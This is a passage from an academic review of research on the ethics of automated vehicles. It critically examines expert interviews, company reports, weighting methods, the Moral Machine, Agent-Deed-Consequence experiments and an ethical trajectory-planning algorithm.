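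Fewer experts thought that a car should consider whether people are good or valuable to society (five) or that it should protect its occupants whatever happens (three). Because each expert faced different follow-up questions, Milford and colleagues accept that they can't say whether the group cares more about numbers or rules. They also warn that the results probably apply only to Western settings.

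The researchers describe the remaining six experts' answers as evasive or avoidant. One expert said the car might brake before it reached the boulder. Another would steer away from the nearer pedestrian to gain time to stop, and a third wanted the car to distribute risk instead of choosing between two outcomes. The researchers got no rich data from these answers, but the answers contain the sort of knowledge that makes these people experts. An interviewer collecting domain ethics could have followed up by asking how much risk the car should move from one person to another.

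*'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025), the third study, examines what the experts think about machines making life-and-death decisions at all. They felt that humans will ultimately be responsible for what the cars do, and that a machine's decisions lack human characteristics such as gut feelings and emotions. Some nevertheless preferred to leave the decision to the machine. One possible reason, given by an expert in *All things equal*, is that a machine actually obeys the rules. Some of these experts may therefore see the absence of gut feeling as a defect, and others as an advantage.

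Milford and colleagues conclude that far more work is needed to unify expert opinion. It isn't obvious that anyone should try. Discussion could help if the experts disagree because they misunderstand the technology. But if they disagree about whether a killing is worse without human feeling behind it, a unified opinion would only hide that disagreement.

### Company reports and doctors' viewpoints

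*Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, draws on the views of companies in one chapter and doctors in another. For the chapter on companies, Martins Martinho and her co-authors studied 86 reports from 29 companies with permits to test automated vehicles in California. They searched the reports for 21 ethical issues, first by reading and then with keyword software, and compared the results with 238 academic articles.

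More than half of the articles mention the trolley problem, but none of the company reports describes such a dilemma. Companies write instead about "edge cases", meaning rare and dangerous situations, and about the sensors and simulations they use to prepare for them. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to describing a moral choice when it said its vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of its cargo, though that choice is hardly a dilemma. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, and none addressed fairness.

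Martins Martinho acknowledges that companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators. A company might have a detailed policy on how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians but leave it out of its report on legal advice. The reports therefore show what companies are willing to say in public, and the lack of discussion of fairness is weak evidence about what their engineers think.

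For the chapter on healthcare, she surveyed doctors about the ethics of health AI and found four perspectives. Doctors with the first see AI as a helpful tool that will give them time to extend their knowledge and skills. Those with the second strongly distrust private technology companies and demand regulation. Those with the third trust the companies more and consider ethics enough to keep them in check. Those with the fourth prioritize explainable AI, so that doctors stay involved as the technology advances.

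The second and third perspectives show why averaging opinions can be a mistake. If one doctor thinks companies care only about money and another trusts them, the average is a lukewarm opinion that neither holds. But the survey collected opinions about AI in medicine, not moral judgements about patients. Its results would help a hospital decide how to introduce a system, but would not help the system decide whether to press a patient who refuses an antibiotic.

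The thesis also includes a survey of AI ethics scholars, who disagreed even more sharply. The survey found five perspectives, including the view that machines are superior moral agents and the view that they cannot moralise at all. Ethics specialists would therefore not easily replace doctors or engineers on a panel.

### From judgements to numbers

Chloe Gros and her colleagues in the Netherlands have been developing a method that produces numbers rather than themes or viewpoints, which a car can't use in computation. They set out its basis in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), which adopts a framework called augmented utilitarianism.

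Like ordinary utilitarianism, the framework gives each possible outcome a score and prefers the highest. The difference is that the score covers more than welfare. It can include facts about the agent, the action and the person affected, which the researchers associate with virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism respectively. It also includes the perspective of an "experiencer", a person who represents society's values. In the simplest version, the score is

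U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a possible state of the world and each Aᵢ is a morally relevant attribute of it, such as physical harm or the legality of the car's action. The function uᵢ turns the amount of that attribute into a score, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the attribute matters. The car adds up the weighted scores for each option and compares the totals.

Gros and her colleagues call the framework non-normative because society supplies the attributes and weights. This is misleading, since anyone who lets a car act on the weights assumes that society's preferences ought to guide it. A weighted sum also probably fails to capture deontology. If breaking the law is one attribute among several, a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh it, whereas deontologists hold that some prohibitions cannot be outweighed this way.

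Researchers find the attributes by starting with a list and then asking people to rate and extend it. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, took their first list largely from biomedical ethics, reasoning that deciding whom a car should endanger resembles deciding who gets medicine when there is too little for everyone. So the list included "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years, and the option of choosing by lottery.

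The researchers recruited 100 people on campus, aged between 18 and 34, and gave them pairs of critical and non-critical traffic scenarios. In one scenario, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. Participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. In critical scenarios, physical harm had the highest average rating, at 4.61, and social status the lowest, at 1.86. Legality averaged 2.42 in critical scenarios and 3.07 in non-critical ones, while damage to the car rose from 2.01 to 3.80. The researchers conclude that the weight given to each attribute may have to change with the level of danger, which seems sensible.

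The wording of the attributes also matters. Participants rejected social status, but they rated psychological harm second in critical scenarios, often because a person with a family would leave more people grieving. A car that used this attribute might therefore favour parents over single people, even though the researchers classify family status as a form of social status.

The participants split almost evenly on whether the list was complete. The most common suggestion was to consider the car's surroundings, including damage to property, and another was energy efficiency. The researchers added both and noted that neither has an equivalent in biomedical ethics. Ethics borrowed from one domain may therefore miss considerations that matter in another.

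In December 2025 the group moved from collecting ratings to estimating weights. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues asked 89 people, mostly students, to make 24 choices each. Each choice offered two actions by a car, described by six attributes, and the option of taking no action. The researchers dropped two participants who failed the attention checks and fitted a multinomial logit model, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly on average. Guessing between the two actions would have been right about half the time, because participants rarely chose no action in critical scenarios.

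The model first checks whether only one option involves severe injury or death. If so, it chooses the other, regardless of the remaining attributes. This rule has the highest priority in the system but the least evidence behind it. The main experiment could not test it, because no choice set severe harm against minor harm. The rule comes from a pilot study, and the pilot that the researchers describe had ten participants.

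Some of the weights are also strange. In critical scenarios, a minor infraction such as briefly entering a bus lane had a weight of −1.71, while a moderate one such as speeding in a residential area had −1.24. The difference may well be noise, but with everything else equal, a car that used these weights would choose the moderate infraction over the minor one.

Gros and colleagues also fit a single set of weights to all participants' judgements for each level of danger. They mention that more complex models can represent differences between people but need larger samples. As with the cyclist, if half the participants thought age irrelevant and half thought it decisive, the model could give age a middling weight that none of them accepts.

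None of these participants took part as traffic experts. In principle, a legislature or another public body would appoint the experiencers, and regulators would check the results against the law. The studies so far show that the method can produce weights, but they give no reason to adopt these particular weights.

### The Moral Machine and the trolley objection

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the largest collection of moral judgements about cars, and anyone with an internet connection could take part. Visitors to a website saw pairs of outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose the one they preferred. The potential victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things, and some were animals. The site gathered about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest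 preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Such a large sample makes the averages precise but doesn't show people's reasons for their choices. Gros and colleagues point out that people might spare children because children seem vulnerable or because they have lived less of their lives, and that the experiment doesn't distinguish these reasons. The format may also have influenced the answers. Social status ranked fifth in the Moral Machine and last in Gros's ratings. Her team suggests several explanations, including the students' progressive views and the website's forced choice between two outcomes. Someone who has to pick between a doctor and a homeless person may use status to break the tie, even if they would call it irrelevant when asked directly.

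The public's preferences also conflict with official guidance. According to Martins Martinho, rule 9 of Germany's ethics code for automated driving prohibits distinctions based on personal features in unavoidable accidents. This rules out favouring the young, as well as the judgements of character that five of Milford's experts wanted. "The Moral Machine experiment" accepts that policy need not follow public preference, but argues that a government would struggle to explain why children get no special status.

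The experts and the public answered different questions in these studies, so their judgements are hard to compare directly. Both groups tended to favour saving more people. The experts also talked about who had accepted the risk, but visitors to the website had no opportunity to do so, and we therefore can't conclude that the public cares less about this. We also can't tell from the comparison whose judgements are more reliable.

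A more basic objection is that these dilemmas are unlike real driving. In a trolley case, the decision-maker knows exactly who will die under each option, whereas a real car has only probabilities. The dilemmas also assume that the car has enough control to choose its victim but not enough to avoid the crash. Critics consider this combination inconsistent, and it must at least be very rare. The objection applies equally to Milford's blind bend and Gros's failed brakes, so using experts instead of the public doesn't avoid it.

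Defenders reply that simplified cases can isolate a moral principle, much as an experiment isolates a cause. They add that automated vehicles will still crash, and that milder versions of the dilemma are plausible. Martins Martinho gives an example from the literature in which a bus swerves into a car's lane on a bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Nobody is certain to die, but the choice affects who bears slightly more risk.

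This reply justifies asking experts about risk, but not asking them whether a car should kill a cashier or a lawyer. An autonomous car constantly makes small choices about risk, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Experts could judge many such cases if researchers gave them the speeds, distances and chance of injury, and their training would be of some use.

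## Judging drivers by character, rule-following and outcome

A group at North Carolina State University studies the ordinary driving decisions that crash dilemmas leave out, such as whether to speed up when a traffic light turns yellow. The group uses the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, a psychological account of how people reach moral judgements, and hopes that developers will one day use it to program automated vehicles.

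### The three inputs

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the model in 2014. According to the model, people judge a situation by evaluating the character and intentions of the person acting (the agent), the action itself (the deed) and its results (the consequence). Each evaluation is positive or negative, and people combine the three into an overall judgement of how acceptable the situation is.

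Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, connect each input to a family of general theory: the agent to virtue ethics, the deed to deontology and the consequence to consequentialism. They suppose that people's intuitive judgements match some of these theories' precepts, not that most people know the theories.

For driving, the deed input is whether the driver follows the traffic rules. The list of inputs comes from general theory, while domain ethics supplies the content of this one. This way of combining the two is simple but loose, because a deontologist needn't think that anyone has a moral duty to stop at an empty junction.

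The model makes clear predictions when all three inputs agree. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, give the example of an observant ambulance driver who drives a burned patient carefully to hospital, where the patient recovers. People should find this acceptable. They should find it unacceptable when a terrorist drives into pedestrians and kills several of them. Mixed cases are harder. In another of their examples, a drug dealer carrying illegal goods drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital, but the child dies. The verdict depends on how much each input counts. In its simplest form, the judgement is

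J = b + w₁A + w₂D + w₃C

Here b is a baseline, A, D and C are each +1 or −1, and the w's are weights. If the weights are 1 for the agent, 2 for the deed and 0.5 for the consequence, the dealer's case scores half a point above the baseline (−1 + 2 − 0.5). If the agent's weight is 2 instead, it scores half a point below. Until someone measures the weights, the model fits almost any verdict on a mixed case.

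### From a proposal to virtual streets

*Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, 2020) suggests the model as an alternative to the usual debate about whether cars should be "selfish" or utilitarian. Dubljević argued that it explains how human moral judgement can be both flexible and stable, which nobody had yet reproduced in AI. For instance, people judge a bad deed less harshly if the agent meant well and the result was good. In an NC State press release, he also called for vigorous testing in driving simulators before any supposedly ethical car regularly shares the road with people.

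In 2023 Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Dubljević designed virtual reality scenes for such tests. They objected that trolley cases ignore the driver's character and the small decisions that lead to emergencies. For example, a driver who speeds through a red light may then have to choose between colliding and swerving into traffic. According to NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the 'Trolley Problem'*, the team created seven scenarios with eight versions each, covering every combination of good and bad agent, deed and consequence. They had run only pilot tests by then but hoped to recruit thousands of people.

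*Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljević, 2025) adapts the model to automated driving. For a vehicle, the three inputs become its driving style, its compliance with the rules and the way it distributes risk. Replacing outcomes with risk is an improvement, since a car has to act before the outcome is known. But the group's experiments so far have used human drivers and known outcomes.

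The model also appears in work on healthcare. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* (2026) presents it in a discussion of clinical decision support, software that advises on medical decisions without making them. The paper's examples are general, such as a benevolent person whose lie leads to an innocent person's injury.

### The 2025 experiment

Pflanzer and his colleagues ran the first test of the model on traffic. They recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, through a mailing list and through philosophy departments in the United States and Canada. Of the 390 people who began the survey, 306 finished it. The researchers excluded 32 of these for giving the same answer to every item in a set of questions, which left 274.

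The experiment used two written stories in a 2×2×2 design, so each of the three inputs could be good or bad. In the first story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school when the light turns yellow. The parent either stops or accelerates to beat the red light, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the second, a man who is either compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog is driving his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He either obeys the rules or ignores a stop sign, and either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

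Each participant read one randomly chosen version of each story. They rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was for them personally and for society, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The two ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them.

Across both stories, each input affected the ratings in the expected direction. Obeying the rule raised the average rating by 2.73 points, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. Good character added about 2.1 points, going by the reported test statistic. The researchers' statistical model explained about half of the variation in ratings for the school run but about 8% for the pet story, a result that was not statistically significant.

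Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that the pet story may not have varied the moral features effectively, and they repeated their analysis on the school-run story alone. Their explanation is plausible, because a man's feelings about a stray dog have little to do with how he drives a cat to the vet. However, they had included two stories to show that the model's predictions hold in different situations, and most of their evidence comes from just one, about a parent at a yellow light.

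With the school-run analysis, they report the following average ratings:

| Driver | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule | Gain from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 | 1.80 |
| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 | 3.18 |

Obeying the rule adds about 3.2 points for a good driver but only 1.8 for a bad one. The simple formula would make the two gains equal, so it needs an extra term for the combination of agent and deed. Similarly, a good outcome adds about 2.1 points for a good driver and 0.8 for a bad one.

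The ratings partly support what Dubljević wrote in 2020. A caring parent who breaks the rule scores 1.7 points higher than an abusive parent who breaks it, so good character seems to mitigate a bad deed. But it doesn't excuse the deed, since the caring rule-breaker scores about the same as the abusive rule-follower, and both are below the midpoint of the scale. The gains may also be unequal because participants already rated the abusive parent so low that they had little room to lower the rating further for running the light.

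### Did the philosophers' theories matter?

Pflanzer and colleagues expected the weights to depend on which ethical theory a person favoured, with deontologists caring most about the deed, consequentialists about the outcome and virtue ethicists about the agent. To test this, they asked participants how far they agreed with 11 statements about what matters in moral judgement, such as whether people have good intentions, respect their obligations or cause suffering. A computer then sorted the participants into three groups, putting people with similar answers together.

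Contrary to expectation, no group gave any input a significantly different weight, either across both stories or in the school run alone. Pflanzer and colleagues read this as a sign that philosophers rely on shared intuitions about traffic, perhaps even a "universal core". Dubljević went further in NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, saying that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that "we can generalize the findings".

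The evidence is much weaker than that. The questionnaire had a reliability of 0.635, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and researchers usually want at least 0.7. If it measured people's theories poorly, real differences between the theories could have disappeared in the noise. (This figure may be a little unfair if it covers all 11 statements together, since statements about different theories needn't go together.)

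The groups are a bigger problem. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, which is fewer than five for each version of a story. The 159 "virtue ethicists" agreed strongly with the statements for all three theories. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored 5.47 on the deontological statements, while the deontologists scored 5.15. They also scored higher on the utilitarian statements than the utilitarians did. They seem to have thought everything on the list was important, rather than favouring virtue ethics in particular. Comparing them with the other two groups therefore doesn't tell us much about what happens when people hold rival theories.

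A null result also doesn't show that the groups are the same. To show that, the researchers would have had to set the largest difference they would treat as negligible and then rule out anything larger. They also estimated separate weights for each participant and compared them across groups, but each participant had rated only two versions, which is too few to determine three weights. The pet story doesn't help either, because if its details hardly influenced anyone's ratings, there was almost no effect for people's theories to change.

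The experiment gives only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion, although the estimated effect of people's theories in the school run was close to zero, which slightly supports it. The conclusion may well be true, because Toulmin's commissioners also agreed about many cases despite holding different theories, and most theories can condemn an abusive parent who races a traffic light.

### The same stories in text and video

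The group published a larger test in September 2026. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, recruited ethicists through the mailing list of a bioethics journal and kept 457 of them for the analysis. About half read slightly adapted versions of the school-run and pet stories, and the rest watched computer-generated videos of them. The average ratings in each format were as follows:

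| Input | Text: good | Text: bad | Video: good | Video: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5.01 | 3.95 | 5.97 | 2.25 |
| Deed | 3.79 | 5.17 | 4.94 | 3.28 |
| Consequence | 5.47 | 3.50 | 4.18 | 4.05 |

The ethicists who read the stories rated breaking the rule as more acceptable than obeying it. In 2025, nearly the same stories and a similar sample produced the opposite result. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for the difference. They suggest that readers may have seen running a stop sign as a breach of convention rather than a moral wrong, particularly compared with the driver's cruelty or kindness. That would fit the doubt about whether the deed input measures deontology.

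The ethicists who watched videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, but whether the car crashed hardly affected their judgements. Only the driver's character had a clear effect in the same direction in both formats. That effect may depend heavily on the stories, in which the bad drivers were an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards animals. Rudeness or impatience might have made much less difference.

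The researchers also tested 146 students, who watched 15 scenes from five stories on a 360-degree screen. All three inputs had the predicted effects. Good character added 3.27 points to the students' personal ratings, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rules and 0.73 for a good outcome.

Once again, preferred theory made no significant difference to how the ethicists or the students weighed the inputs. Students with different preferred theories did differ in how high their personal ratings were overall. But a Bayesian comparison favoured, by about 63 to 1, a model in which they all responded to the details of the stories in the same way. This is better evidence of shared weights than anything in the 2025 paper, but it comes from people without formal training in moral philosophy, who are probably only weakly attached to any theory. The ethicists' groups were more balanced this time, with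 142 to 149 people in each.

Oddly, students classed as deontologists rated rule-breaking slightly above rule-following. This may be an artefact of the design. The researchers left out the versions in which character, rule-following and outcome were all good or all bad, so the driver was good in two-thirds of the remaining rule-breaking versions but in only one-third of the rule-following ones. The deontologists may just have liked the good drivers.

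Obeying the rule had a substantial effect on the ethicists' ratings in both text and video, but in opposite directions. Combining the two formats therefore gives a misleading null result, in which obeying the rule appears to make almost no difference and the Bayesian comparison favours leaving it out by about 13 to 1.

### From judging drivers to programming cars

Even if the weights were stable, developers couldn't simply copy them into a car. The drivers in these stories are all human, and it's unclear what would count as a car's character. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car could show good character through gentle acceleration and braking or courtesy at junctions. But these behaviours are also deeds and affect the risk to other people, so a designer might count them two or three times. Developers also can't use a weight based on people's feelings about child abuse to decide how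 much to value smooth braking.

The agent input could instead refer to the passenger's purpose. Cecchini and colleagues' example of a good agent is a driver rushing an injured person to hospital. This makes moral sense and resembles the allowances that traffic law makes for ambulances. However, the car would need some way to check the claim, since passengers who were only late for work could claim an emergency.

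The participants also knew how each journey ended. Suppose two parents accelerate at the same yellow light and take the same risk, but only one has an accident. Participants who rate that parent lower are responding to moral luck. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that respondents should judge decisions by their expected consequences. A car should therefore not be programmed with the weight that participants gave to known outcomes.

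The choice of philosophers is a further limitation. It suited a test of whether people's ethical theories affect their judgements, since philosophers are more likely to hold such a theory, but the survey didn't select people for their knowledge of road traffic. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest taxi drivers, police officers and public transit drivers as future participants. Until someone tests these groups, the experiments show only how specialists in general ethical theory judge road cases, which is part of what Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended.

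Three inputs may also be too few. Gros and colleagues list the ADC model as one alternative to their own framework, augmented utilitarianism, which they prefer partly because its moral attributes are more detailed. Even when a car passes a cyclist legally, there is still the question of how much space it should leave, and "good deed" is too coarse a description to settle that.

### Using intuitions to choose a system's values

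The group has also described how experiments like these could help to choose an AI system's values. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, reject two simpler methods. A committee of experts may overlook the variety of values in society, and the public may not trust the principles it chooses. Developers who follow the majority's preferences may build the majority's prejudices into the system.

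Their intuitionist method begins with moral intuitions, which they define as moral judgements people make automatically and confidently. They argue that intuitions are a better starting point than personal preferences because thinking morally inclines people towards cooperation, and because confident judgements tend to be stable. The intuitions can be about particular cases or general principles, and come from experts or laypeople.

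In the first step, researchers collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might warn participants about the effects of wording or tell them that a question is controversial. In the second step, researchers look for reasons that justify the intuitions and connect them with moral and psychological theories. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that researchers try to improve the judgements before reasoning from them.

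Some disagreements will remain after both steps. Cecchini and colleagues call a disagreement a "reasonable intuition conflict" if the two intuitions support opposing cooperative views of an AI application, neither comes from bias, and both are backed by compelling reasons. One of their examples is the conflict between people who want automated driving to improve public transport and people who value the freedom of owning a car. The third step leaves such conflicts to political debate, and countries may settle them differently.

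The main objection to the method is that flawed intuitions will produce flawed conclusions ("garbage in, garbage out"). People can be confident and wrong, and recording a society's racist intuitions accurately doesn't make them less racist. Cecchini and colleagues reply that their experiments would filter out many biases and that exchanging reasons would expose others. This reply is fair for biases that psychologists have a tested way to reduce. To reduce hindsight bias, for instance, researchers can describe other ways an event might have turned out, or give an expert's estimate of the probability of harm.

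The paper on the 2025 experiment reports neither precaution. Participants learned whether the driver had an accident, but the paper mentions no estimate of how likely an accident had been. It also doesn't mention asking participants how confident they were, so we can't tell which ratings were intuitions in the researchers' own sense. The results are therefore not yet the filtered intuitions that the method requires.

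Critics can also object that the filter is circular, because researchers have to assume some moral norms to decide what counts as a bias. Cecchini and colleagues accept this, and take their norms from liberal democracy and scientific practice. Those norms are probably enough to exclude racial prejudice, but they help less with the ethicists who judged rule-breaking differently in text and video, because neither source establishes which format provides better conditions for judging. Elsewhere in the paper, Cecchini and colleagues recommend virtual reality because it is more realistic. But the ethicists who watched the videos barely distinguished between a safe journey and a crash, and few people would want a car to do the same.

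## Turning ethical principles into a vehicle's choice of path

The participants in the Agent-Deed-Consequence experiments rated journeys that had already ended. An automated vehicle has to choose a trajectory, meaning its path and speed for the next few seconds, before anyone knows the outcome. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left exposes the car's passengers to more risk from the truck, while moving right exposes the cyclist to more risk from the car. Wherever the car drives, it distributes risk, even if its developers never considered how.

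*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that makes this distribution explicit. The planner combines principles from general ethical theory with road traffic norms, as Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend.

### From candidate paths to risks

The planner first generates candidate trajectories. For each one, it estimates the probability p that the car will collide with each road user and the harm H that the collision would cause.

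To estimate p, a neural network predicts the most likely path for each of the other road users, with a spread of less likely positions around it. The planner then calculates the chance that one of these road users will be in the same place as the car.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change someone's velocity. For road user A colliding with road user B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

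Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root is the speed of the two parties relative to each other, and the fraction makes the change in velocity larger for the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

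An S-shaped curve converts this into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for protected road users, such as people in cars, and unprotected ones, such as cyclists. The last constant depends on where the impact occurs. H is in effect the probability of a serious injury.

The risk to a person is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is its harm, so a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.05. Since risk changes along the path, the planner uses the highest risk at any moment. This is simple, but it treats driving close beside a cyclist for three seconds as no worse than doing so for half a second.

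The planner next sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, partly by checking whether any risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value, R_max. It may use a path above this limit only if it has no better option. In the researchers' illustration, overtaking some cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them. Finally, the planner scores the candidates at the best available level and follows the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty normally covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but when no valid path exists the planner considers risk alone. It repeats this process after each time step.

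### The principles as formulas

The maximum acceptable risk is one of five ethical principles in the planner. The other four determine the cost of risk.

For total risk, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, the planner averages the risks of the n road users it has detected:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

This is the utilitarian part of the planner. For equal treatment, it averages the differences in risk between all pairs of road users:

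J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2)

The term for the worst-off uses harm instead of risk:

J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

Geisslinger and colleagues trace this term to Rawls's theory of justice. It penalises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and a higher γ reduces its influence. This principle has the weakest justification of the five, because Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society and its least advantaged members, not about individual driving decisions. The term may also often have no effect on the choice of path. For example, if an oncoming truck could conceivably hit the car on every available path, the greatest possible harm is about the same on all of them.

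The responsibility term is

J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, with 0 ≤ rᵢ < 1

where rᵢ is a road user's share of responsibility for the danger. The planner subtracts this term, so the risk to a responsible person counts for less. The whole cost of risk is then

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The planner accounts for traffic law mainly through rᵢ. It calculates the area each road user could legally reach in the time available, and assigns them responsibility for a collision outside it. It also assigns motor vehicles a small responsibility however well their drivers behave, because they pose more danger than pedestrians and cyclists do. A driver who runs into the car in front is also responsible, because they had options that the driver in front lacked.

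Several of the vehicle experts whom Milford and colleagues interviewed would agree that a pedestrian in the wrong place bears some responsibility for a crash. But Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount for each offence to future research. They also concede that their planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. It couldn't excuse a small child either, because it ignores age.

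Another problem with the formula as written is that it divides total risk, but not the responsibility term, by n. With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5, it would add a third of the responsible person's risk and subtract half of that person's risk, so a path that put them in more danger would score better. Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving the two terms the same weight prevents this, so they probably meant to divide both by n.

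### Choosing between two paths

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches from ahead. On path A it stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. On path B it pulls out further. The risks are invented:

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest | Summed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
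| Path B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Total risk favours path A. Equal treatment favours path B, and so does concern for the worst-off, if we take the worst-off to be the person at highest risk. We can combine the three by multiplying total risk by a weight w and adding the other two figures. Path A then scores 0.06w + 0.15 and path B scores 0.08w + 0.05, and the car chooses the path with the lower score. The two tie at w = 5, so the car chooses B below that weight and A above it. Whether w should be above or below 5 is a moral choice that better sensors could not settle, because w expresses how much extra total risk is worth accepting for the cyclist's sake.

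The weight also has meaning only within its formula. If the planner averages the risks and the differences, as Geisslinger's does, instead of adding them, the weight at which the paths tie changes to w = 7, even though the risks are the same. A regulator who prescribed a weight of 6 would therefore get path A from one formula and path B from the other.

Measuring who is worst off by harm rather than risk can reverse the choice that principle recommends. Suppose path A gives the cyclist a 10% chance of a harm of 0.5, and path B gives the passenger a 5% chance of a harm of 0.6, since a head-on collision would be more violent. If these are the greatest harms anyone could suffer on each path, the planner's worst-off term favours A, even though A gives the cyclist the highest risk of anyone.

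The equality term causes a more serious problem, because it can favour a path that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Suppose all three people face a risk of 0.03 on a path C, which is worse than B for the oncoming driver and no better for anybody else. C still beats B in the simple score above whenever w is below 2. It also beats B in Geisslinger's formula when the principles have equal weights, provided the greatest possible harm, comfort and progress are the same on both paths. This happens because the average risk is about 0.003 higher on C, while the average difference in risk is about 0.007 lower. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Developers could avoid the problem by discarding any such path before scoring the rest, but the four steps that Geisslinger and colleagues describe don't include this.

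In his thesis, Geisslinger derives the weights from an experiment with human participants, treating each answer as an inequality that the weights must satisfy. In the example, someone who prefers B to A must have a weight of 5 or less. Like Gros's method, this measures what people prefer but doesn't establish whether a car ought to act on those preferences.

### The simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard planner that doesn't consider risk. They gave the ethical planner's principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did.

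Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced the highest risks because a collision does them more harm.

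The results from simulated accidents are less impressive. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to the small number of accidents and to unavoidable inaccuracies in estimating risk. Both explanations are plausible, but the second is worrying because the planner minimises risks that it estimates itself. The first result therefore mainly shows that the planner works as designed, and only the accidents could show whether it makes people safer.

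### Later planners

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that Geisslinger's planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. Their example is an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The planner has the car's exact intended path, so it may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't know that path and has less chance to react.

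They claim that the earlier planner ignores two differences between road users: how badly a collision would hurt them and how well they can predict each other. They seem to be wrong about injuries, since the formula for Δv assigns far more harm to the cyclist than to the car. But they are right about prediction, because Geisslinger's planner estimates how uncertain the car's predictions of other people are, but not how uncertain those people's predictions of the car are.

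Tolksdorf and colleagues define an egoistic cost, which covers the car's risk of colliding with any other road user, and an altruistic cost, which covers the others' risk of colliding with the car. The collective cost is the average of the two. It is proportional to the total risk, with later moments discounted, and has no separate term for equality or the worst-off, although they describe it as balancing everyone's risks.

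They simulated 683 scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how well other road users could predict the car. Altruistic planning had the worst overall results because it put the car in a lot of danger without consistently making other people much safer. So in these scenarios, minimising total risk already made the car accept some risk for other people's benefit. The other road users could not react here either, and the researchers set their uncertainty about the car by hand because models of what road users expect are still at an early stage.

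They also mention a published comment objecting that Geisslinger's planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The planner's use of Rawls supports the first objection. The second is less damaging, since conflict between principles is the reason a planner needs weights.

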